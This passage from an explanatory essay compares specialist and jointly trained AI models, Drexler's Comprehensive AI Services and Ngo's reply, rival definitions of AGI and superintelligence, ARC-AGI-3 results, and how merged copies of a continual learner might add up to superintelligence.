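| Field | Specialist in that field | Trained on all five together | Combined from specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 74.0 | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| Programming | 61.9 | 59.9 | 61.1 |
| Science | 30.0 | 30.4 | 31.2 |
| Following instructions | 75.2 | 77.4 | 76.5 |
| Tool use | 59.1 | 60.7 | 61.4 |

The jointly trained model beat the mathematics specialist at mathematics. It trained for 1,000 steps against the specialist's 400, but if it drew on the pooled problems in proportion to each subject's share, it spent the equivalent of only about 250 steps on mathematics. Practice in other subjects seems to have more than made up for the smaller amount of mathematics. The mathematics specialist also beat the science specialist on one of the science tests, by 58.5 to 53.8, perhaps because the questions needed more calculation than scientific knowledge.

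These are examples of positive transfer, which is likely when tasks share structure. Checking a calculation, keeping track of conditions and working through a problem in order are useful in both mathematics and science. Training on any one of the other four subjects alone did almost nothing for tool use, but adding them to tool-use training helped. A model may need some practice in calling tools before it can apply its better reasoning to tool use.

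Not every kind of reasoning transfers well. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model reached about 97% on a logic test after training on logic problems but levelled off at roughly 30% after training on other subjects. Training one model on several tasks can also improve its performance on some at the expense of others. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) reports that training on many languages together can reduce performance on those with plenty of data, which presumably benefit least from the others.

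Larger models may be less prone to interference between subjects. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) tested models by putting worked examples from one subject into the input and asking about another. The examples often made models with 3 to 7 billion parameters perform worse, but did so much less often for models with 12 to 32 billion. Since this is in-context learning, it doesn't show that larger models also avoid interference during training. But it is a reason not to assume that results from 4-billion-parameter models apply to the largest ones.

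### Specialised parts inside one model

A developer can also build specialisation into a single model. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, instead of one. For each token, a small router scores the experts and the layer runs only the k with the highest scores:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the token's internal state, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it, and the sum covers only the k chosen experts. With 64 experts of equal size and k = 2, each token uses one thirty-second of the experts' weights. The model can therefore store many more weights than it uses to process any one token.

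Routing can reduce negative transfer because, when two tasks use different experts, training on one doesn't change the other's experts. The tasks still share the rest of the network, where they can help or harm each other. The experts needn't correspond to subjects such as medicine or law, since the router selects experts separately for each token in each layer that has them, and each expert's role is learned during training.

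Goldfeder and colleagues see the use of routing as a sign that sharing every parameter equally has limits. That seems fair, but a model that uses routing still isn't a collection of specialists in the ordinary sense. AlphaFold can predict a protein's structure by itself, whereas an expert taken out of a language model can't do any job because it depends on the layers before and after it.

### Comprehensive AI Services

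A large collection of specialised AI systems might have general ability even if no single system does. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes a model called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which each service performs a particular task for a person or another program. He defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, so a collection of services is generally intelligent if it includes the service of developing new services.

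Suppose a hospital asks for a tool that identifies rashes. One service works out what the doctors want and asks about anything unclear. Others propose a design, train the tool and test it. A monitoring service then collects the tool's mistakes from every hospital that uses it, and the developers' systems use them to train a better version. The tool doesn't need to learn during use, and the services that built it don't need to be able to diagnose rashes or modify themselves.

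Drexler thinks the usual definitions of superintelligence blur the distinction between skill and learning capacity. If a drug stopped a brilliant engineer from forming long-term memories, we would still recognise her intelligence from her work.

A service that performs only one task can also have very broad knowledge. Drexler's example is translation, where knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology helps a system choose the right words. He sees a safety advantage in such services, because developers can thoroughly test a fixed product with a definite task before they release it. He finds no compelling reason to build a single agent that does everything and keeps changing itself.

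To be comprehensive, however, the development services would have to cover tasks that nobody foresaw. Together, they would need about as much general learning capacity as the single agent they are supposed to make unnecessary. CAIS spreads this capacity over many components and the people who direct them.

### Whether integrated agents would win

The main reply is that a single agent may eventually outperform a collection of services. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) is sympathetic to the idea that services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI, but he doubts that this arrangement would last.

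One reason is that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he kept revising it as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas and another write the essay. Even if each hand-off worked 98% of the time, a job with ten hand-offs in a row would succeed only 82% of the time.

Ngo also argues that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services needed the same faculties, combining the services would be more efficient, especially if the combined system could pick up new tasks quickly without retraining. The result would be much like the AGI that Drexler considers unnecessary. Ngo accepts that a system can have modules, but he thinks it will be uncompetitive if people have to specify, or even understand, what each module does and how the modules communicate,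 because training usually finds better arrangements than people can design.

Separate services have practical advantages. The hospital could replace a faulty rash tool without retesting its radiology model. Ding and colleagues' model lost its gains in mathematics while it learned to answer questions and write stories, which couldn't have happened to a separate mathematics model.

Drexler and Ngo were writing in early 2019, before it was common to adapt one large pre-trained model to many jobs. That practice supports Ngo's point about shared faculties. A language model's knowledge of English is useful for law, medicine and customer service, and it would be wasteful to train a separate model from scratch for each.

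Current products still follow Drexler's model in some ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes one model that writes software, operates a computer and does mathematics, along with separate systems that review its actions and stop those that seem unauthorised. OpenAI improves the model in a development process outside its ordinary use. This combination of a broad model and surrounding services gives some support to both writers.

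### Broad and purpose-built systems in three fields

General models now do extremely well in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its general model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, compared with 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, also a general model. Astra also scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's mathematics comparison includes no system built only for that subject.

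The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, allows a comparison between specialised and general systems. In 2024, Google DeepMind's purpose-built AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems. A year later, an advanced version of the company's general Gemini model solved five of six. The comparison is rough because the problems were different and Google DeepMind had also given Gemini extra training in theorem proving.

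Astra's score shows that a broad model can excel at mathematics, but not that general training alone produced the skill, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how much of the training was mathematics. The results in *To Mix or To Merge* suggest how much focused training matters. The base model scored 9.7 on one mathematics competition. It scored 56.0 after training on 14 million examples, about 3 million of them mathematical, and 81.2 after further joint reinforcement learning. The final model was broad because it had received heavy training in several subjects.

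Protein structure prediction is a better case for the specialist. AlphaFold remains the main example of what a purpose-built system can do, and Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialisation to remain useful even if future designs need less human knowledge of proteins. OpenAI's results for Astra cover life sciences and medicinal chemistry but include no separate test of structure prediction. However, a general model that can run AlphaFold and interpret its output doesn't need this skill in its own weights. Together, the two could predict structures as well as AlphaFold alone and also help with the rest of a biologist's work.

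In programming, the specialist in *To Mix or To Merge* beat the jointly trained model by about 2 points. Some of that lead may have come from extra practice rather than specialisation, because the specialist had nearly twice as much programming practice in reinforcement learning, if the joint model again drew on the problems in proportion. When the researchers compared five specialists trained for 200 steps each with one model trained on everything for 1,000 steps, the broad model averaged 4.15 points higher across nine tests. Even the programming specialist was trained broadly until late in its training, learning from the same 14 million examples as the other models, fewer than a third of which were code.

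## AGI defined by performance and by the ability to learn

Whether a model such as GPT-6 Astra is an AGI depends partly on whether AGI is defined by what a system can do or by what it can learn to do.

### Doing tasks and learning to do them

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether a system must be able to do tasks straight away or must be able to learn them. The second is the scope of the tasks, which can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

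OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This defines AGI by performance on important human tasks. It covers plumbing, because people pay for it, but not looking after one's own children. OpenAI may care less about the term now than it did in 2018. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the company's newer principles as increasingly about the present.

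Two other performance definitions cover most cognitive tasks that humans can do. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) divides AGI into levels, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult. ARC Prize defines AGI by the ability to learn, and requires a system to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

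This table shows one way to place these definitions and some related ideas on the two axes:

| Scope | The system must do the tasks | The system must be able to learn the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Hassabis's general intelligence |
| Anything important | — | Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) |
| Anything humans can do | Morris and colleagues; Hendrycks and colleagues | ARC Prize |
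| Anything important that humans can do | OpenAI | Sutskever's mind that can learn every job |

Some definitions and tests involve both performance and learning. Goldfeder and colleagues say that universal intelligence emphasises ability over adaptability, but AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, starts with no skills and has to learn everything. They also mention a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a random kitchen. The test measures performance on a task, but the machine must first learn where the cups are.

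Goldfeder and colleagues think a good definition of AGI should describe something feasible, be consistent in what it calls general, and let people measure progress. They find fault with every definition they list. OpenAI's wording appears twice, once under OpenAI's name and once, by mistake, under Morris's. They call it impossible to assess in one entry and inconsistent in the other, though they say that a definition can fail in several ways.

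They argue that a performance definition requires an endless series of tests, while a learning definition provides a measure, the speed of learning. But testers can measure that speed only on particular tasks, which someone still has to choose. A performance definition can also use a finite list of tests, as Hendrycks and colleagues' definition does.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues rate a system on its performance and its generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise the performance levels, which start above systems with no AI:

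| Level | Required performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, an earlier Go program from DeepMind, is a Virtuoso Narrow AI. Language models from around 2024 reached only Emerging AGI, because their abilities were broad but inconsistent. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which they equate with Competent AGI.

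Competent AGI may be harder to reach than it sounds, because AI systems are compared with skilled adults. For translating Japanese, these are presumably people who can read Japanese. Nobody is skilled at most of the things people can do, so an average adult might count only as Emerging across the whole range of tasks.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists six principles behind the levels. One is to judge a system by its potential, so a system that could do a job counts even if no employer uses it. Another is to include metacognitive tasks, which involve managing one's own thinking or learning. A performance definition can therefore include learning a new skill among the required tasks.

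*Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that generality has only two values in this scheme. Suppose one system reaches the median on 55 out of 100 cognitive tasks and another on 99. If "general" means most tasks, both are Competent AGI, although only the second could replace the other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead propose five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

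### Ten abilities and one missing memory

Hendrycks and colleagues base their definition on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by analysing how people's scores on many tests vary together. They divide cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and classify a system as AGI if it scores all 100 points.

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
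|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history and culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, finding typos | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0% | 0% |
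| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge without inventing it | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple things quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The scores are from October 2025, well before GPT-6 Astra, so the pattern of strengths and weaknesses is now more interesting than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. The storage tests, which most adults would find much easier than calculus, include recalling a grocery list, summarising the end of a story from the day before, and laying out a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week.

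Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI models' inability to retain what they learn to amnesia. Developers work around it by putting whole codebases into the input or letting the model search documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these methods "capability contortions", because they use one strength to make up for a weakness. They think long inputs take too much computation for work that builds up over weeks and can overload the model's attention. They suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the weights as the model gains experience.

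It isn't clear that a system's memories have to be stored in its weights. Suppose an assistant saves your grocery list to a file and reads it back the next day. A strict tester might give it no marks for that item because the list isn't in the model's weights, while another might give it full marks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition lets testers decide how to treat memory, how to weight the abilities, and how to combine the scores. The definition also doesn't make clear whether a system can pass if it acts only when prompted.

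How the ten scores are combined matters a lot. Full marks for storage would have raised GPT-5's score only from 57% to 67%, which makes the missing memory look like a modest defect. If we multiplied the scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and multiplication may suit that comparison. They warn that a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired by having no long-term storage, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

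The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. One sample question is to give the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, and another is to find the value of k that makes the integral of kxe^(−2x) from zero to infinity equal 1. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a degree, so many graduates would fall short.

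Even a perfect score wouldn't show how quickly a system learns a trade. The storage tests measure whether it retains what it has learned. In another test, worth one point, it has to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards when told only whether each attempt was right. A system could do well on all of these and still need ten times as much practice as a person to learn plumbing.

### The same five cases under four definitions

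The definitions are for AI systems, but applying them to people too helps show how the definitions differ. The Morris column uses the Competent level of AGI.

| Case | OpenAI | Morris and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | No | No | No | Yes, if we count from birth |
| Average adult | No | Probably not | Probably not | Depends which humans set the standard |
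| Frontier model with fixed weights | No | Arguably | Not without lasting memory | Perhaps, within one session |
| The same model fine-tuned for one trade | No | Only if its other skills survive | No | Depends how much learning capacity it keeps |
| Efficient learner that knows little | No | No | No | Yes, if it can learn every human skill |

An average adult does not meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, because no single person outperforms others at most kinds of paid work. Sutskever has similarly said that a human being is not an AGI. "General" in this definition therefore means a broader range of abilities than any one person has, which doesn't make the definition wrong.

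Performance and learning definitions differ most clearly when applied to a system that learns efficiently but can't yet do much. Suppose it can do 5 out of 100 jobs at first, learns two more every week and never forgets one. If an AGI has to be able to do most of the jobs, the system becomes one in week 23, when it reaches 51, though its learning capacity hasn't changed. Under a learning definition, it could have counted as an AGI from the start, when it couldn't do 95 of the jobs.

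By contrast, a model with fixed weights might do 80 of the jobs on its first day and still do only those 80 a year later, apart from any it can learn temporarily from its input. The fine-tuned version is harder to judge because it may have hidden skills or may have lost some.

Whether a newborn counts as an efficient learner depends on when we start measuring. A school-leaver could become a plumber in a few years, but a baby would need about twenty. The baby is therefore a slow learner if we measure from today, but both are efficient by human standards if we measure from birth, since every plumber was once a baby.

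Performance definitions are more useful for deciding how to use a system now, while learning definitions are more useful for planning ahead. A hospital that wants help with X-rays next month needs to know how well a model reads them, and the model's ability to learn unrelated tasks is irrelevant. A medical school whose students will qualify in six years should consider what AI systems could learn by then, because a list of their current skills will soon be out of date.

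Neither kind of definition helps a government much in judging whether a model is dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that policy should depend on particular capabilities, especially in cyberattacks, virology and autonomous AI research. A system could fall short of AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car, and still threaten national security. Hendrycks published the definition with ten abilities seven months later. The two papers are consistent, because the later one also treats AI that could cause a pandemic or attack power grids as separate from AGI, and allows that such AI could arrive before AGI.

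### The claim that AGI has arrived

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, they look for abilities in many fields and strong performance within each. They don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no individual human has either. They also think people often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence.

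Chen and his colleagues consider three increasingly demanding levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and good conversation, as in Turing's imitation game. Other researchers in San Diego found that people in that game judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The next level is expert performance, such as a gold medal at an academic olympiad and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and his colleagues say that the best models reach the first two levels, and that this is more than we ask of other people before calling them intelligent.

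This is a performance standard, as Chen and his colleagues show when they answer critics who say that language models need far more data than children do. In a passage quoted in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they reply that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who needed only one. This reply works only for people who already accept a performance definition. Most of us would bet on the second master to learn Go faster, and on Chollet's definition of intelligence that difference is what matters.

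Elisa Freschi, who quotes the passage on Daily Nous, thinks the gap in data suggests that babies recognise patterns while models learn through sheer quantity. The gap is evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show that models find no patterns. Chess programs play far more games than any human and still learn strategies that work in new positions.

Another reply is that a system could give good answers without being intelligent. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues on Daily Nous that a large enough table could store a good answer to everything anyone might type. It would pass any test that uses a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. For a conversation of 1,000 characters with 30 possible symbols, the table would need about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ entries, so nobody could build it. Maudlin says this doesn't matter, because the example only has to show that good answers and intelligence are different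 things.

A table that stored an answer to every possible question would answer well, which shows that good answers alone don't prove intelligence. On Chollet's definition, the table would get no credit for learning, because it would have all its skill before the test began. But such a table would be impossibly large, so any real system that answers a huge variety of new questions well must have found a shorter method than storing every answer. This is why good answers are such strong evidence in practice. Whether the shorter method counts as intelligence is a further question, and a learning definition at least offers a way to investigate it.

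Chen and his colleagues also deny that intelligence requires autonomy. They compare language models with the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. Will Conner objects on Daily Nous that general intelligence may require forming new goals when circumstances change. OpenAI's charter is partly in line with Conner's view, since it defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems. An oracle could therefore be an AGI for Chen and his colleagues but not for OpenAI.

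In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and his colleagues of changing what AGI means. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that good benchmark scores are poor evidence of such competence. Developers can train models on questions very like those in the test, and the models may then do badly when circumstances change only slightly.

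They also argue that the same behaviour can come from different processes. In an experiment from the 1960s, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen. That didn't mean pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else. In a more recent study, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but gave confident answers where people withheld judgement because there was too little evidence.

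Both examples are stronger reasons to improve tests than to distrust them altogether. Giving the pigeons a different task would soon have shown how narrow their skill was, and the researchers discovered the models' overconfidence by looking at their answers. The worry about familiar questions is more serious, and it means that a convincing test of general intelligence should include problems the system hasn't practised.

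*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, disagrees with some details of the argument by Chen and his colleagues, but objects more to the question they ask. It also criticises them for slipping from general intelligence to the technical term AGI. This criticism seems right, because someone could accept all their evidence about current models and still deny that any of those models is an AGI as OpenAI's charter or ARC Prize defines it.

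### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test how well a system learns something it hasn't practised. Its turn-based games, such as a maze with guards and moving patrols, come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize counts each player's actions to measure how much experience of the game the player needed. A player who tries every possible move may still win, but will use far more actions.

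To find out how people do, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they completed. People solved every environment.

GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter are the best from a series of runs at different levels of reasoning effort, which ARC Prize published in September 2026:

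| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The gap seems to come mainly from how much information the model could keep as it played. In the standard harness, more reasoning usually helped, perhaps because the model had to rebuild its understanding of the game from its notes. When it could keep its earlier reasoning, additional reasoning made hardly any difference.

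Astra's score of 62.7% depends on both how many levels it solved and how efficiently it played, so it isn't simply the share of levels solved. The benchmark squares a player's efficiency. If every level counted equally, Astra could get the same score by solving all the levels with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by matching the baseline on 63% of them and failing the rest. ARC Prize observed that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, which suggests something closer to the second case.

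Which score is fairer depends on what we want to know. The standard harness treats every company's model the same way, so 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with its rivals. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. OpenAI cites the higher score when it claims Astra "saturates" the benchmark. That score is a better guide to what customers could get from Astra with OpenAI's own tools. The conditions that produced it may also be closer to those of the human players, who didn't have to forget their reasoning between moves and start again from notes.

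For Hendrycks and colleagues, preserved reasoning might be another capability contortion, because it helps the model during a game without giving it long-term memory.

With the adapter, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could solve the games. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill that a human can learn, including many that take years and have no clear point of success.

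### Which humans set the standard

Many adults also struggle with unfamiliar tasks. Some can't follow a new board game until somebody explains it, and many give up on learning to use a new phone. If a model fails a puzzle that half of adults would also fail, that doesn't show that it falls below the human level.

ARC Prize's baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so players who gave up don't affect it. Suppose that ten people try a level and six finish, in 20, 24, 30, 34, 40 and 60 actions. The baseline is 32. If we count the other four as slower than all six finishers, the median of all ten is 50. A person who needed 50 actions would score 41% against the baseline, even though that is typical of the group.

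Astra's result with the adapter is therefore a little more impressive than "better than the median human" suggests, because the comparison leaves out the people who did worst. Weaker models' results also look better after this correction. A system that scores 41% on this imaginary level has done about as well as the typical person who tried it.

The phrase "as efficiently as a human can" in ARC Prize's definition also doesn't specify which human. If the standard is the fastest human learner of each skill, no person meets it, since nobody learns languages, mathematics and the violin as fast as the best learner of each. If the standard is a typical adult, a system could meet it even if it would never master the mathematics that a few people learn easily. Anyone who claims that a system learns at the human level should specify which people they are comparing it with, and on which skills.

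## How superintelligence differs from AGI

A system that matches a typical person on most cognitive tasks counts as AGI under several definitions, but few people would call it superintelligent. Definitions of superintelligence differ on whom the system must outperform, by how much, and whether it must already have the skills or only be able to learn them.

### Outdoing one person or thousands

In an early definition from 1965, the statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Turing's, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. He called this process an "intelligence explosion".

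The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term "superintelligence" standard with his 2014 book of that name. He defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". His "virtually all" allows a few exceptions, unlike the "all" in Good's definition.

Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. In mathematics, for example, a speed superintelligence might finish a decade's work in an afternoon, and a collective superintelligence might divide that work among thousands of minds. A quality superintelligence might have an idea that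 no number of human mathematicians would have had.

Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system must do this in no more than about a tenth of the time, and for virtually all tasks that matter to people. For example, 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 person-years of work, and the system would have about one year to do better.

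Genewein and colleagues fix the available technology at 2010 levels because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a fixed date, a group of people could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem. The researchers judge that ten years with 2010 technology wouldn't be enough to build one.

| Definition | Compared with | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
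| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | The median human | Match them on most cognitive tasks |
| Ultraintelligence (Good) | Every individual, however clever | Far surpass them in all intellectual activities |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Humans | Greatly exceed them in virtually all domains |
| Superintelligence (Genewein and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Outperform them on virtually all tasks, in a tenth of the time |
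| Superintelligence (Sutskever) | No one in particular | Be able to learn every job |

Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test, under which a system is superintelligent only if help from a large group of humans would not improve its performance. They decided against it, partly because it could suggest that people would be obsolete. Even if people had nothing to add to the system's thinking, someone would still have to use it to produce results that people find worthwhile.

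AlphaFold doesn't meet their definition, however well it predicts protein structures, because strength in one domain can't make up for weakness in the rest. Even if it could do in a day what tens of thousands of biologists couldn't do in a decade, it would pass the test for that one task and fail it for nearly all the others, such as translating a contract or planning a hospital's rotas.

A system that reaches expert level in every field, but no higher, is harder to classify. It would have a wider range than any individual, since nobody is an expert in every field. But a large group of people can also include an expert in every field, and can put thousands of them to work on one problem. Genewein and colleagues say that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between AGI and their own threshold. It would not meet Good's definition, because it wouldn't surpass the best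 person in any field.

### Sutskever's student

In his interview with Patel, Sutskever said that a human being is not an AGI, because a person has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning to acquire it. He thinks the idea of AGI "overshot the target" and that pre-training encouraged this mistake. More pre-training made a model better at nearly everything at once, so people came to imagine AGI as a finished system that could do everything.

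He himself imagines a "superintelligent 15-year-old" whose release would include a period of trial and error as it learned to be a programmer or a doctor.

This defines superintelligence by the capacity to learn rather than by skills already acquired. Sutskever would call the student superintelligent on its first day, even though it might not yet be an AGI by Genewein and colleagues' standards.

The two accounts differ less if we score a system over its whole life. Genewein and colleagues recommend this for comparisons with AIXI, which also starts with no skills. Suppose a fixed system scores 70 out of 100 every year, while a learner scores 0 in its first year and 100 in every later year. The fixed system leads 70 to 0 after one year, but over ten years the learner averages 90.

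It is less clear what makes the student "super", since an ordinary 15-year-old can also learn to be a programmer or a doctor. If the difference is speed, the definition should specify how much faster the student has to learn. If the difference is that one mind could learn every job, an ordinary student falls short mainly for lack of time. Patel asked whether a superintelligence would learn extremely fast, have a bigger pool of strategies, or be more powerful in some other way. Sutskever answered that people have different intuitions and didn't choose between these possibilities, though he expected a superintelligence to be very powerful, especially if it ran on a continent-sized cluster of computers.

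The blog post *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q* objects that Sutskever describes a future learner without any theory of how to build one. He had told Patel that he has opinions about the machine-learning principle behind human learning, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them in detail. The objection is a good reason not to rely on his forecasts, but it doesn't count against his definition, because people can define a machine long before they know how to build it, as Good did.

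### How copies could add up to a superintelligence

Patel suggested two ways in which a learner of this kind could become superintelligent. It might become good enough at AI research to improve its own learning algorithm, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Or copies of it might learn different jobs throughout the economy, and its developers might combine what they learn. The argument from copying doesn't require any change to the algorithm. It has four premises:

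1. The system learns a job about as well as a person does.
2. Developers can run many copies and give them different jobs.
3. Developers can combine what the copies learn in one system without losing much of it.
4. A system with all of those skills is superintelligent.

The first premise isn't true of deployed language models yet, because their weights stay fixed during use. The argument is about a future system that can keep learning for as long as it is in use.

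The second premise is the most secure. Developers can copy a program together with its memory, so each copy starts with everything the original knew, whereas every new surgeon has to go through the whole training. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, if recent trends hold, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold each year. After five years, running 1,000 copies would cost about as much as running one does now.

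Suppose a developer places 1,000 copies in 1,000 different jobs for six months, which is roughly how long Patel thinks a new employee at Sutskever's company needs to become productive. Together, the copies gain 500 years of experience, more than a person would gain in twelve 40-year careers.

Some of this learning is the same in every job, such as how to follow instructions or calm an annoyed customer. If this shared learning makes up 40% of what each copy learns, the merged system gains only about ten weeks' worth from it, however many copies there are. The remaining 60% differs from job to job, so it adds up across the copies to 300 years.

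That is still far more than any person could learn, but the merged system would have only six months' experience of each job. It would be a useful newcomer in 1,000 workplaces but perhaps not an expert in any of them, unless lessons from some jobs made it better at others. The total of 500 years is also small by Genewein and colleagues' standard, as it is only 0.25% of the work that 20,000 experts do in a decade.

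The developer could instead give all 1,000 copies the same job, gaining 500 years of experience in it. But if the copies learned separately, they would each make many of the same beginner's mistakes. Merging them every week would work better, because each copy would start its second week with 19 years of combined experience, and over the six months the copies would have 26 rounds in which to build on what others had discovered.

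Human history gives Patel's argument some support. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways for AI systems to keep improving, which are better designs, a growing store of reusable knowledge, and division of labour. They compare these with genetic evolution, cultural evolution and cooperation. In recent human history, most of the gains came from culture and cooperation, while people's brains changed very little. They point out that Einstein couldn't have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. Patel's argument also relies on shared knowledge and division of labour, without any change to the learner's design.

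### Merging what the copies learn

The third premise is the most doubtful. Merging is easy if the copies have the same weights at every step. Each copy computes how its latest experience should change the weights. The developer then averages these changes and applies the result to every copy. With ordinary gradient descent and equal amounts of data, this is equivalent to training one model on all the copies' data.

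Another reason to merge copies often is that they are harder to merge after learning separately for six months, because different weights can produce the same skill. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right answer is four times the input. One copy might learn a = 4 and b = 1, and another a = 1 and b = 4. Both are always right, but if we average their weights, a and b both become 2.5, and the network multiplies its input by 6.25. If the copies had drifted apart less, so that one had a = 2.1 and b = 1.905 and the other had the reverse, the averaged network would have multiplied its input by about 4.01.

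A developer could also train one model on records of everything the copies did, or have it learn from their answers. In *To Mix or To Merge*, a model that learned from five specialists came within a point of each specialist or beat it. This is encouraging, but the test covered only five subjects, far fewer than 1,000 jobs, and every further round of training could cause forgetting or reduce plasticity.

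Some lessons also conflict. If one copy learns to drive on the left in London and another learns to drive on the right in Paris, the merged system has to learn both habits and when to use each. This is easy with driving, but it would be harder to combine the habits of a copy that learned to act on incomplete information in an emergency department with those of a copy that learned to check everything twice in a tax office. The merged system might apply either habit in a third job where it does harm. There may also be legal obstacles to merging, for example if it would share a bank's customer details with a rival.

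Superintelligence may not require merging the specialists. The developer could keep all 1,000 separate and send each task to the right one, much as in Drexler's proposal. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances, so they could count the whole collection as one superintelligence. But merging would let one system apply what it learned in one job to another. A thousand jobs form 499,500 pairs, and for most of them, probably nobody knows both jobs well.

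### Experience that takes time

No stretch of the 500 years of experience is longer than six months. A copy that starts work as an accountant in January never reaches the end of the financial year. Adding more copies would add more of these stretches without making any of them longer.

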